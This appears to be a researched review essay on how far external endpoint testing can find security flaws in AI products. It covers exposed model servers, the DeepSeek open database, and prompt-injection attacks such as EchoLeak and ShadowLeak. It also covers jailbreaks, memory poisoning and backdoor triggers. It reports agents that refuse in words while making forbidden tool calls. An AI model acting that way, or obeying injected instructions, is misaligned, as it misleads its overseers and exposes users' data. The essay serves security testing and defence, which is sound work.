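# Disclosed AI product flaws that automated endpoint testing found or could have found

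## What endpoint testing is and when a flaw is within its reach

Endpoint testing means looking for security flaws in a product from outside. The tester sends requests to the product's endpoints, the network addresses where it accepts them, and judges the product by its responses. The tester has no source code and no access to the machines the product runs on. Security professionals also call this black-box testing. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026), which proposes a way to evaluate AI agents that do such work, says practitioners "must reason only from externally observable behavior".

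Critics hold that endpoint testing misses the worst flaws in AI products. Its defenders point to a series of disclosed flaws that someone found, or could have found, by sending a few requests from outside. Much of the dispute is about which flaws the testing could have found, which is unclear without an account of what the tools do and what counts as a finding.

### The parts of an AI product

An invented furniture shop has a chat assistant on its website that takes questions about deliveries. The customer sees a chat page, which sends each question to a route, one of the addresses that the shop's API provides for programs to use. The shop's software adds the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which the customer normally can't see. It then passes the whole text to a model server, the machine that runs the language model and returns a reply. To find out where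 a sofa is, the model may call a connected tool, in this case a small program that looks up orders. A database stores the orders and the conversations.

The shop wants the chat page and the API to answer the public. The model server, the database and the order tool should accept requests only from the shop's own machines, but they do so only if someone has configured them properly. In *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for 15 common programs used to run language models and counted 320,102 services reachable from the public internet. Almost half were Ollama, a popular model server.

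A service that can be reached may still require a login or key. If it requires neither, it is unauthenticated. When the researchers sent requests without a login to a sample of installations of each program, about 80% of the Ollama servers responded, compared with 0.5% of the installations of Open WebUI, a chat page that people often put in front of Ollama.

Some flaws lie in the model's behaviour. A direct jailbreak is a user's own message that gets a model to break its operator's or developer's rules. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that the model follows after reading it in content such as an email or a web page, where the attacker has hidden it. The attacker doesn't need to open the chat page. Other flaws are ordinary web flaws in the systems behind a chatbot. One example is a missing object-level check (also called IDOR or BOLA), which lets a customer get another person's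 order by changing the order number in a request. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities (CVEs) mostly lists flaws in software that many organisations install, so a mistake in the furniture shop's own settings would probably never appear there.

### Four kinds of tool

An exposure scanner finds internet-facing machines and checks which services respond, which versions they are and whether they require a login. *Pushing Alias Resolution to the Limit* (2023) describes a scan that first sent a single packet to a chosen port (a numbered connection point on a machine) at addresses across the internet. It then contacted only the machines that had responded and collected the banner, the text that identifies a service. *siForest* (2024) describes Censys, a company that scans the entire public IPv4 address space, the older and smaller of the internet's two numbering systems, and sells the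 results as an index.

The next step is to identify the program that is running and check whether it is open. Hou and colleagues used a similar index, FOFA, and recognised each program by its usual port, its page title or a line in its response header. They took 158 routes from the programs' public documentation, sent requests to them on a sample of servers, and sorted the replies into successes, denials and errors. A request that succeeds when the server should have denied it counts as a finding. Because a port number alone is weak evidence of which program is running, *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery* (2026) describes a staged procedure that probes default ports first and counts only the candidates that pass later checks.

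Vendors and volunteers package such checks for reuse. In Nuclei, a widely used scanner, each check is a template that specifies a request and the rules for judging the response, as ProjectDiscovery's *The Ultimate Guide to Finding Bugs With Nuclei* explains. Some checks are weaker than they look because they only infer flaws from a version number. Tenable's *Ollama Multiples Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes one that relies on the version an Ollama server reports about itself, and notes that the scanner has not tested for the flaws.

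A web application scanner sends fixed families of malformed requests to a web application to detect known classes of flaw. As *XSS Peeker* (2014) describes, the scanner crawls the site, lists every place that accepts input, inserts test strings from its database and applies a rule to each response, such as checking whether the inserted text comes back in the page. Crawling is difficult, and *Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scanner that logs itself out as soon as it starts exploring because it follows every link. The paper's scanner uses a language model to guess what a user would do next, and on 12 open-source applications it covered about twice as much on average as the other scanners.

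Even on pages it reaches, a scanner of this kind looks only for what its rules describe. *Active Scan*, a manual page for the free web application scanner ZAP, warns that no automated scan will find logical flaws such as broken access control. Simon Bennetts of the ZAP project explains on its user forum that such flaws require context to understand, so they need human testers "or potentially AI based testing" (Haakon and Bennetts, 2026).

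Many connected tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format through which assistants call outside programs. A scanner can treat an MCP server like any other API. The add-on that ZAP (2026) announced in May lists everything such a server offers, sends a representative request to each item and then applies ZAP's existing rules. At its release, the add-on had no rules for risks specific to MCP, such as instructions planted in a tool's description.

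A prompt scanner sends a model many test prompts and judges whether each reply is a failure. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) compared four scanners and found that each pairs attackers with evaluators. The attacker takes prompts from a stored list or has a model write new ones. The evaluator searches the reply for certain strings or has a model classify it, with an error rate of up to 37% in the versions tested.

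An adaptive prober is an AI agent that tests a system from outside and chooses each request based on earlier responses. Lin, Jones and colleagues built one called ARTEMIS, described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025). A supervising model keeps a task list and starts sub-agents. When a scan finds something interesting, a sub-agent probes it in the background, and a separate module tries to reproduce each result before ARTEMIS reports it. On a university network of about 8,000 machines, with student-level access, the better of two configurations submitted 11 findings, 9 of them valid, and came second in a field that included ten human professionals. ARTEMIS ran on 2025 models, so this result is better read as a lower bound on what adaptive probers can do.

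The distinction between fixed and adaptive tools is not sharp. ProjectDiscovery now lets Nuclei users describe a check in plain language and have AI write the template. PyRIT, one of the prompt scanners in Brokman and colleagues' comparison, has a mode that composes each message based on the last reply, which makes it an adaptive prober limited to chat. A workable rule is to call a tool fixed if its requests, or the recipe for them, existed before it first contacted the product.

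### When a tool could have found a flaw

A flaw that somebody found by other means was within reach of a tool if it meets four conditions.

1. Access: a tester can reach the endpoint with no account, or with an ordinary one that any customer could open.
2. Trigger: one request or a short sequence of requests sets off the flaw.
3. Recognition: a machine can tell from the response that something has gone wrong.
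4. Prior check: the check that would have caught the flaw existed before the disclosure, or was generic enough to need no knowledge of it.

An automated tester can mistake a failed attempt for a successful one. ARTEMIS once reported that it had logged in with a default password because the server returned "200 OK", the standard code for success. In fact, the login had failed, and the server had sent ARTEMIS back to the login page, which loaded successfully and returned that code. A person looking at the screen would have seen at once that the login had failed. The most dependable signals are those that could not appear by accident, such as a private detail that the tester planted in a second account.

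Whether a flaw meets the prior-check condition depends on when the check became available. Tenable's *Ollama Unauthenticated Access* (2024) documents a check from June 2024 for Ollama servers without a login, so a person who stumbled on such a server in 2025 found something that a fixed tool could already flag. The case of DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company that left a ClickHouse database open in January 2025, is less clear. Tenable's check for recognising ClickHouse, *ClickHouse Detection* (2025), dates from 7 February of that year, and its web check for a missing login, *Clickhouse API Unauthenticated Access* (2025), from 26 September. These dates don't settle whether a scanner could have found the database, since another vendor's tool may have had the check earlier or a generic check may have been enough. They do show that the truth of a claim like "any scanner would have caught it" depends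 on which tool was used and when.

The conditions yield four reach grades for disclosed flaws, and the furniture shop can supply an invented case for each.

"Found by a tool" applies when the disclosure shows that a tool found the flaw, so there is no need to judge whether one could have. For example, a researcher's exposure scanner checks a range of addresses for model servers, and the shop's server returns its list of models without requiring a key.

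The label "Found by hand where a fixed tool would have sufficed" applies when a person found the flaw but all four conditions hold for an exposure scanner, a web application scanner or a prompt scanner. Suppose a customer asks the assistant what its instructions are, and it prints the whole system prompt, including a supplier's discount code. Prompt scanners already tested for this kind of disclosure, and a judging model can recognise a system prompt in the reply.

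"Needs an adaptive prober" covers flaws that meet the access, trigger and recognition conditions but for which no ready-made check would have produced the right requests. Suppose the order tool lacks an object-level check. An agent could open two accounts, place an order from each, work out which number in the traffic identifies an order, and request the second account's order while logged in to the first. Getting back the second account's address would confirm the flaw. A fixed scanner would miss it because both the request and the reply are well formed. The grade means that an adaptive prober could find the flaw, though any given one might not.

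"Out of reach from outside" covers flaws that no outside request triggers or no response reveals. For example, every night the shop copies its customers' conversations to a folder that all of a contractor's staff can open. The chat page and the API still work correctly, so testing them would not reveal the flaw.

### Why almost everything looks findable afterwards

A published disclosure usually includes the request that worked. A reader who has seen it finds the flaw obvious and easily forgets that the tester began with thousands of possible requests and no reason to prefer that one. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, which Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, define as the belief, among people who know how something turned out, that it was easier to predict than it really was. In their example, a doctor is sued for missing a tumour on an early X-ray that looks fine to the unaided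 eye. A second doctor, who has a later X-ray on which the tumour is unmistakable, testifies that the first should have seen it.

The classic experiments on hindsight bias come from Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper. People who were told how an event turned out rated that outcome as more likely, even when what they were told was false. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful replication of the paper, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The case for the bias rests more on the wider literature, which Roese and Vohs put at over 800 papers, with evidence from fields including medicine, auditing and the courts.

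Lin and colleagues took four flaws that human testers had found and ARTEMIS had missed, then had the agent search for each again with hints at five levels of detail. It found every flaw at least once, but it found the SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider slip commands to a database, only with the most detailed hint. At the two vaguest levels, it submitted many findings but rarely the right one. The agent could carry out the attacks but needed to be pointed to the right spot, which a published disclosure does.

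A 2026 test using source code rather than endpoints supports the same point. After Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found a 17-year-old bug in the FreeBSD operating system, Fort isolated the faulty function and gave it to eight small or cheap models for *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. All eight spotted the bug. A reader then gave one of them the repaired function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort, whose company sells a competing system, reran the test on six models, three times each. All six caught the bug every time, but only one reliably cleared the repaired code. He says that none of this amounts to finding the bug unaided.

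A reach grade needs protection against hindsight, and the prior-check condition provides most of it by excluding checks written after the disclosure. Fort's repaired function also raises the question of how often the same check would have raised a false alarm. The grade "found by hand where a fixed tool would have sufficed" needs the most suspicion because it is a judgement about a scan that nobody ran. Roese and Vohs distinguish using new knowledge to plan the next test, which is ordinary learning, from using it to judge people who didn't have it, which is an error. The fact that a scanner could have found a flaw therefore doesn't show that the company was negligent.

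### Discovery and detection

"Finding a flaw" can mean discovering an unknown flaw in a product or detecting a known problem in one deployment. A researcher who works out that a certain request crashes Ollama has discovered a flaw that affects everyone running that version, and the discovery will often lead to a CVE. Someone who later notices that the furniture shop still runs the old version has detected that flaw in one deployment. Noticing that the shop's server has no login is also detection, but of a misconfiguration, and Ollama's developers may have nothing to fix.

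Fixed tools mostly detect flaws that somebody else has already discovered. According to ProjectDiscovery's *What are Nuclei templates?*, its staff and volunteers add templates "as vulnerabilities are discovered". Web application scanners are a partial exception. A scanner that has never been run on the shop's website can still find an injection flaw there that nobody knew about, because injection is a known class of flaw.

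The distinction between product flaws and deployment flaws is also less clear for a service that only one company runs, because the product and the deployment are the same thing. For other products, the distinction makes a large difference to how many flaws are counted. An exposure scanner that flags ten thousand Ollama servers without a login has found one misconfiguration ten thousand times, and the CVE catalogue may not list it.

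## The case that endpoint testing misses the flaws that matter

Critics of endpoint testing have different kinds of systems in mind. Researchers on AI audits consider how much of a model's inner workings a company should open to an auditor. Agent-security researchers study assistants that read email and call tools. Professional testers compare scanning from the public internet with what they can do once a client gives them passwords. Some of the limits these critics describe are permanent, while others apply only to testers without an account.

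### The audit argument

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) made the version of this argument that others still cite, in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. White-box access adds the model's weights and internal activity to what a black-box tester sees, and "outside-the-box" access adds source code, training data and deployment details. A model accepts so many inputs that a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter, and will miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Queries can show that a failure exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can show that there are none. The auditor also can't test the system's parts separately, so if a filter blocks a harmful reply, the auditor can't tell whether the model behind it is safe on its own.

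Later work on audits makes a similar argument. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats black-box access as the minimum and says that high-stakes questions may need more. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, of which black-box access is the lowest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, repeats that a successful jailbreak doesn't show why the safeguard failed, though it also credits black-box methods with "strong empirical performance".

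In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much it could see of the audited model's internals. Extra queries and computing power helped more than internal access in estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for catching a company that reported the model's response to a different input. For detecting lies by language models, a little internal access brought most of the benefit. They also cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not.

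None of these tasks is much like finding an open database, because one response can confirm that a database has no login, while a hidden objective may never be apparent from any single reply. Black-box tests can show only that failures exist, which is a serious problem for certifying a model as safe but not for disclosure, which only reports failures. Black-box testing also has an advantage here, because its results come from the system as it actually behaves, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Only the audit argument's point about outside-the-box access carries over to product security. No request to the furniture shop's chat page would reveal who can open its nightly copies of conversations.

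### Attacks that arrive by email

Agent-security researchers object more directly that indirect prompt injections reach the model through content it reads, a route which a scanner never tests if it only sends messages to the chat page. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security non-profit OWASP, calls retrieval "a second input channel" and recommends testing it separately.

One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats. The research team at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data from Copilot by sending an employee an email (Ravia, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, 2025). The team reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it in May. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists severity ratings of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft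 and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. It lists no known exploitation.

The attack worked only if several conditions held. Copilot needed access to the employee's mailbox and to confidential information. The email had to get past a classifier that Microsoft had installed to catch hidden instructions. Then the employee had to ask Copilot a question for which the email seemed relevant, so that Copilot would retrieve it. Copilot had to follow the email's instructions and put confidential details into a part of its answer that the browser would load automatically. Finally, the browser's request had to go through a Microsoft address that the page already trusted. The employee didn't need to click on anything, which is why people call the attack "zero-click", but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) states that the attack assumes an employee who uses Copilot at least occasionally.

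A scanner testing a company's Copilot from outside would not find EchoLeak. The flaw fails two of the four conditions for reach. It fails the access condition because only employees can log in, and the trigger condition because nothing happens until an employee asks a question.

But Aim's researchers were outsiders too. Ravia says that they didn't know how Copilot's retrieval engine worked, because Microsoft has not published the details. They could, however, both send the email and ask the questions. Any tester with a Copilot subscription can do the same by putting an invented secret in a file, sending an email to the test account, asking a question, and watching whether the secret arrives at a web server that the tester controls. That set-up satisfies access, trigger and recognition.

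EchoLeak still does not meet the prior-check condition. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, counted a dozen earlier products with similar flaws. All of them combined private data, exposure to an attacker's text and a way to send data out. A ready-made test could have looked for that combination, but Microsoft's safeguards would have blocked it, and Ravia describes a good deal of digging to get around them. EchoLeak therefore belongs under "needs an adaptive prober" if both accounts are supplied, and is out of reach otherwise. It is doubtful that an AI agent of early 2025 would have found the whole chain. The catalogue entry marks the attack as automatable, but this means that attackers who already know how it works could automate it.

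### Harm that doesn't appear in the reply

A prompt scanner judges a model by what it writes, but an agent can do harm without writing anything objectionable. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time simulated tools for jobs such as looking up patient records, and used fixed rules to decide whether each tool call was forbidden. All six sometimes refused a request in words while making the forbidden call anyway. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to check first that the action was authorised, out of about 4,500 planned jailbreak runs with that prompt. A case only counted if the final reply contained a refusal and none of the planted personal data, so a scanner that read the reply would have recorded a pass.

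In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) put each harmful request to five open-weight models in separate conversations, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the requests it had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The second version also named particular tools, which may account for some of the difference. A company that tested only the chat version would still have thought its agent safer than it was.

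In both experiments a few lines of code could recognise a forbidden call, so the harm was easy to judge once the researchers could see it. A tester outside the company can see some of this harm. If the product lets customers connect their own tools, the tester can connect one that logs every call it receives. A call that changes something, such as issuing a refund, may leave a record in the tester's own account. But if a call reads from the company's database and the model keeps the returned data out of its reply, an outsider would see no trace of the call, although an attacker wouldn't get the data either.

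Stolen data can also leave by a route the victim can't see. ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which could search the web and read a connected Gmail account. A crafted email could make the agent visit an attacker's web address and send inbox data there. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the request came from the service's side, so it might not appear in the user's browser or in monitoring on an employer's computers. A tester who owned the receiving address would see the request arrive.

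*ChainFuzzer* (2026) illustrates what partial inside knowledge adds. It describes a testing tool that maps how an agent's tools can feed into one another, then searches for prompts that exploit those connections. The tool found 365 flaws in 19 of 20 popular agents, and 82.74% of them required several tools in sequence. That percentage is weak evidence about agents in general, because the tool was built to look for such sequences. Each finding included a prompt that triggered the flaw, so an outsider could in principle have sent the same prompt. Inside knowledge helped the tool decide where to look and confirm what had happened, much as hints helped ARTEMIS.

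### Logins, second users and waiting

Strobes, a company that sells AI-driven security testing, says on its page *Black-Box Agentic Scanners* that an agent with only a web address can't log in as two different customers, so it will overlook missing object-level checks and other flaws in what users are allowed to do. Supplying accounts lifts this limit, it says, but the test is then "no longer black box". Its difference with Casper and colleagues is mostly over what that term means. Strobes uses it for testing without credentials, whereas they use it for testing in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, as a tester with two customer accounts still does. Strobes acknowledges a commercial interest in its conclusion that clients need several kinds of testing.

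Testing over a long period is harder than testing with several accounts. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorted 116 papers by the part of an agent each concerns and by how long an attack takes to unfold. In some attacks, a document corrupts the agent's long-term memory in one session and changes its behaviour in another, perhaps weeks later. Chu found no benchmark that tests attacks of this kind. A scanner that starts a new conversation for every prompt and never checks the agent again later would also miss them.

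Yet the survey also includes an attack called MINJA, which uses ordinary queries to plant false entries in an agent's memory and has a 98.2% success rate at planting them. Because an attack like this starts at the chat page, a tester could plant a harmless false entry from one account and come back later, from that account or another, to see whether it had any effect. The missing benchmarks suggest that few people test this way, even though they could.

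Research topics are similarly unbalanced. In *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026) reviewed 85 papers and found that 66% dealt with attacks on a model's inputs, such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, while only 4.7% dealt with flaws in its actions, such as tool misuse. They think this doesn't match the real risks. The figures count papers, so they can't show how common each kind of flaw is in products, but they are a reason to expect that test lists drawn from the literature will include few tests for tool misuse.

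### False assurance

A company that scans its product and finds nothing may conclude that the product is safe. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out how wrong such a conclusion can be for a model that behaves well except when its input contains a certain trigger. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share in real use, and L the extra harm when the trigger is present. After m random tests, any method of estimating the risk in real use will, in the worst case, be wrong on average by at least

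(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m.

If the trigger is very rare in testing, the second factor stays close to 1 and the tests barely reduce the error. Srivastava gives the everyday example of a model tested almost entirely on polite text and then used by habitually abusive people.

The result for adaptive testers is much weaker, although it sounds just as bad. The guaranteed error is at most εL/4, which is tiny when the trigger is rare. Srivastava can make a trigger both rare for such a tester and common in real use only by assuming a cryptographic secret that the tester lacks. This result is a reason to worry about deliberately planted backdoors, but it has little bearing on a server left unprotected by mistake.

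In ordinary security work, false assurance has more mundane causes. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), by the security firm NVISO, argues that test suites designed for deterministic software fail on AI. A model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time, so a single clean run is weaker evidence than it would be for a login form. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. Adaptive probers also read the site they are testing, and PortSwigger's *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities* warns that instructions planted in a comment or blog post can change what such a scanner does next.

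These are good reasons not to treat a clean scan as proof that a system has no flaws, but they don't cast doubt on a flaw that a scan has found and confirmed. OWASP recommends deciding beforehand which parts of the system to test and how thoroughly, then listing the untested threats in the report, on the principle that "coverage gaps are findings".

### The limits that remain

Testing with accounts and test data answers much of the critics' case, but it takes more setup than scanning. An exposure scanner can check hundreds of thousands of servers because it needs only their addresses. A test for a flaw like EchoLeak needs a subscription, a mailbox, planted files and a server to catch the leak, and the tester has to arrange most of this again for each product. Testing with one's own account also finds flaws in the product, not in other customers' deployments of it. A tester who subscribes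 to Copilot can discover that it follows instructions in hostile emails, but not that a particular company has given it access to the payroll.

Some limits remain however many customer accounts the tester has. Strobes points out that an external agent can't explore a company's internal network or see how far an intruder could move through it. That requires an agent installed inside the network, which is no longer endpoint testing. Customer accounts also don't show what staff and administrators can do, or give access to source code, training data or internal logs.

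## The case that endpoint testing is undervalued, and the DeepSeek database

Defenders of endpoint testing can accept most criticisms of its limits and still hold that it catches much of what goes wrong in practice. The database DeepSeek left open in January 2025 is a good test of that view because the people who found it described how.

### What Wiz found

DeepSeek became famous within days, and by 27 January its assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's App Store. Researchers at Wiz, an Israeli cloud-security company, examined DeepSeek's systems from the outside. They reported on 29 January that they had found the database "within minutes".

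The researchers first listed DeepSeek's subdomains, the separate addresses under its domain name, and found about 30 that could be reached from the internet. Most hosted ordinary pages, such as the chat page, a status page and the API documentation. Nothing looked dangerous on ports 80 and 443, which websites normally use. The researchers then tried other ports and found two open, 8123 and 9000, on two subdomains, one of which had "dev" in its name.

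Both ports led to ClickHouse, an open-source database that many companies use to store and search large volumes of logs. ClickHouse includes a web page for running queries, and DeepSeek's installation let anyone run them. The researchers asked for a list of tables. One table held over a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats in plain text, API keys and details of DeepSeek's internal services. An intruder would have had full control of the database and, depending on its configuration, might have read passwords and files on the server.

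Wiz didn't test that last possibility. It says its researchers only listed what was in the database and ran no intrusive queries. But they must have read at least a few rows to know that the logs contained chats.

DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it. *Sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to web, Israeli cyber firm says* (Satter, 2025) reports that Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak said this took less than an hour, while CyberScoop's *Wiz researchers find sensitive DeepSeek data exposed to internet* says "within hours". DeepSeek didn't respond to either outlet.

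It also didn't explain the cause. ClickHouse refuses outside connections by default, and InfoQ's *DeepSeek Database Leaking Sensitive Information Highlights AI Security Risks* mentions a theory from social media that an attacker had changed the settings. Wiz's *Securing Cloud Databases*, written with ClickHouse's engineers, treats the case as ordinary misconfiguration. The database accepted connections from the whole internet, its traffic was unencrypted, and its default user had no password. The engineers also found that the edition of ClickHouse packaged for Docker, a common way to distribute software, could create that user without a password, although somebody still had to open the ports. They have since blocked network access for the default user in that edition.

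### Whether a scanner would have found it

People chose the target and directed the search, so the case doesn't count as "found by a tool". But each step, from listing the subdomains to checking for a login, is standard in exposure scanners. The access, trigger and recognition conditions are easy to satisfy here because the researchers needed no account, a single query exposed the flaw, and a machine can recognise a list of tables.

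The prior-check condition is harder to meet, since Tenable released both of its ClickHouse checks after the DeepSeek disclosure. But the danger was known nine months earlier, in April 2024, when a GitHub user, lanced00m (2024), in *AI PRP*, proposed adding a check to Tsunami, Google's open-source scanner, for exposed ClickHouse servers with weak or default credentials. The proposal was not yet a working check. lanced00m noted that ClickHouse was widely used in machine learning. Another participant asked whether an intruder could run commands on the machine itself or only query the database. lanced00m had found no way to run commands but still considered the flaw critical.

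Scans for other databases provide better support. Shadowserver's *HIGH* describes a two-step test used in the non-profit's internet-wide scan for open MongoDB databases. The scanner first checks whether it can reach the database, then requests a list of its contents. If the list comes back without an error, the database doesn't require a login. Wiz's researchers did much the same by hand. Even a scanner without a ClickHouse test could have reported two unexpected open ports, and a person could have finished the test in a browser.

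The DeepSeek database is therefore best graded "found by hand where a fixed tool would have sufficed", though a ready-made ClickHouse check may not have existed in time. The grade also depends on how the scan was set up, because a scan limited to the usual web ports would have missed the database.

### The argument for testing from outside

Wiz concludes that the immediate risks to AI applications come from the infrastructure and tools around the model. It argues that people worry about futuristic threats, while "the real dangers often come from basic risks" such as an accidentally exposed database. One case can't show how often this is true, and Wiz sells products that address the problem. Wiz found DeepSeek's mistake from outside, but the ClickHouse check it offers customers to prevent the same mistake is a host configuration rule, which inspects machines inside the customer's cloud.

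In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products as an adversary might and had conducted more than 80 operations by October 2024. They warn that a tester who ignores the databases, input filters and cloud resources around a model will probably miss important flaws. In one operation, the team scanned the services behind a video-processing product and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. By uploading a specially made video file, a user could make the product's server send requests to internal machines that the user couldn't reach directly.

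The paper doesn't report what share of the team's findings were of this kind, and Microsoft's testers may have known more about their targets than an outsider would. But it offers a partial answer to the audit argument. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that basic techniques often work as well as attacks calculated from a model's internals, which usually require full access to the model. They recommend trying the simple techniques first because real attackers are more likely to use them. Full access may well reveal more about a model, but most attackers don't have it.

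Still, an outsider cannot reach every flaw in the infrastructure. OWASP's (2025) list of incidents includes a flaw in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models. Its severity rating is 8.8 out of 10, but an attacker needs local access to the machine to exploit it.

Defenders of endpoint testing also argue that it takes little time or money. According to ProjectDiscovery, Nuclei can scan thousands of hosts in a few minutes, and anyone can repeat the same check. Shadowserver sends network owners free daily reports of exposed services. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, scans continuously for government bodies, and its *Cyber Hygiene* says one aim is to show how their systems "appear to potential attackers". Wing, in *External Attack Surface Management*, describes the basic techniques as well established and widely available in commercial products, but says everyday practice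 is still catching up.

Outside tests need no cooperation from the vendor, so Wiz could examine DeepSeek without an invitation. But an uninvited tester has to stop early. Wiz could report that the logs contained API keys, but it would have needed DeepSeek's permission to find out what an intruder could have done with them.

Attackers start with the same access as outside testers. Golan Yosef, chief security officer of the API-testing company Pynt, told Communications of the ACM's *AI and Cybersecurity* that anyone from "unsophisticated hobbyists" to organised groups could have entered DeepSeek's database. This shows that an attack would have been easy, but only evidence from actual attacks can establish whether attackers use such openings.

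Another argument is that a product that fails these tests isn't ready for deeper ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the practical goal of security is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. If anyone can read users' chats in an open database, protecting the model against a subtle attack that extracts the same chats raises that cost very little. This is sensible advice about which leak to fix first, but less convincing as a general rule. In the week of Wiz's disclosure, as CyberScoop also reported, the security firm Kela said it had jailbroken DeepSeek's R1 model and got it to produce ransomware and instructions for making toxins. Closing the database didn't fix that problem, and there was no reason to delay testing for it until Wiz had finished.

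Bullwinkel and colleagues insist that people must stay involved in testing. Their team built the testing software PyRIT and relies on it heavily, partly because repeating a prompt many times helps to estimate how often a model fails. But people decide which risks matter and design attacks that combine several weaknesses. They also judge replies on specialised subjects such as medicine, where a judging model is less reliable, and consider how a chatbot's answer might affect someone in distress.

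In one operation, the team used prompts in less widely spoken languages to learn the names of a product's internal functions. It then used hidden instructions to get a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote the prompts by hand, and a fixed scanner would have had little chance of finding that route. An adaptive prober might do better now than in January 2025, when the paper came out, so the paper's warning about designing attacks probably applies less today. Most of its other reasons for keeping people involved concern what a model says. The paper describes conventional security flaws as usually reproducible and easy to assess, and a database with no password is among the easiest to assess.

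### Is an open database an AI flaw?

Critics can reply that DeepSeek's mistake had nothing to do with AI, since the furniture shop could leave its order database open even if it had no chatbot. Matt Guenther of Stratascale, a cybersecurity services company, told Communications of the ACM that following the guidance on access control and encryption in ISO 27001, a general information-security standard, would have prevented the exposure. Computer Weekly made a similar point in its headline, *DeepSeek API, chat log exposure a ‘rookie’ cyber error*. On this view, the case proves that scanners can find open databases, which nobody disputed, but is no evidence that they can find the flaws that language models introduce. Critics can say the same of the web flaws behind Lilli, the internal assistant at the consultancy McKinsey.

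OWASP had trouble classifying the case. It lists the exposure among generative-AI exploits, calls it a cloud misconfiguration, and then tries to match it to a standard list of risks specific to language models. The flaw was a missing password, but OWASP oddly chose overreliance on AI content as one of its two categories, on the grounds that DeepSeek "assumed internal data systems would self-protect".

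Defenders of endpoint testing reply that users' conversations still leak. Sabol (2025) points out in *When Security Fails* that people may type anything into a chatbot, from personal questions to highly sensitive data. The same mistake can therefore do more damage in an AI product, because a chatbot's logs may reveal an illness or an employer's secrets, while an exposed table of furniture orders reveals names, addresses and what people bought.

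An incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, supports a similar conclusion. OECD's *DeepSeek AI Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Information* (2025) labels the case an "AI incident" because the database exposed what users had typed. The label carries little authority, since software generates it and the OECD says the monitor doesn't represent its official views. The software also gives inconsistent explanations, describing the AI system as a direct cause of the harm for one news article and an indirect cause for another.

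Separating flaws in AI products from flaws in AI technology resolves much of this disagreement. The missing password on DeepSeek's database was a product flaw, because customers can't use the chatbot without entrusting their conversations to the systems behind it. The model behaved no differently with the database open, so the flaw was not in the technology. A count of flaws in AI products should therefore include the database, but list it under infrastructure so that readers interested only in models can exclude it.

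### Points in dispute

Four disagreements remain, and the DeepSeek case bears on each.

1. What counts as an AI flaw: if only a model's behaviour counts, the critics keep EchoLeak and the defenders lose DeepSeek. If anything that exposes an AI product's users counts, both cases belong in the record, and ordinary security mistakes may make up much of it.

2. What counts as automated: Satter writes that "scans" revealed the exposed data, whereas Wiz describes researchers who looked beyond the usual ports and followed up on what they found. A defender can credit the software that tried the ports, and a critic the person who decided which ones to try.

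3. The share of the record that outside testing covers: neither Wiz nor Microsoft's team gives a figure, and any figure depends on whether one counts kinds of flaw or individual servers. When Wiz and ClickHouse's engineers wrote about the case, more than 30,000 ClickHouse servers were reachable from the internet, though many of them presumably required a login.

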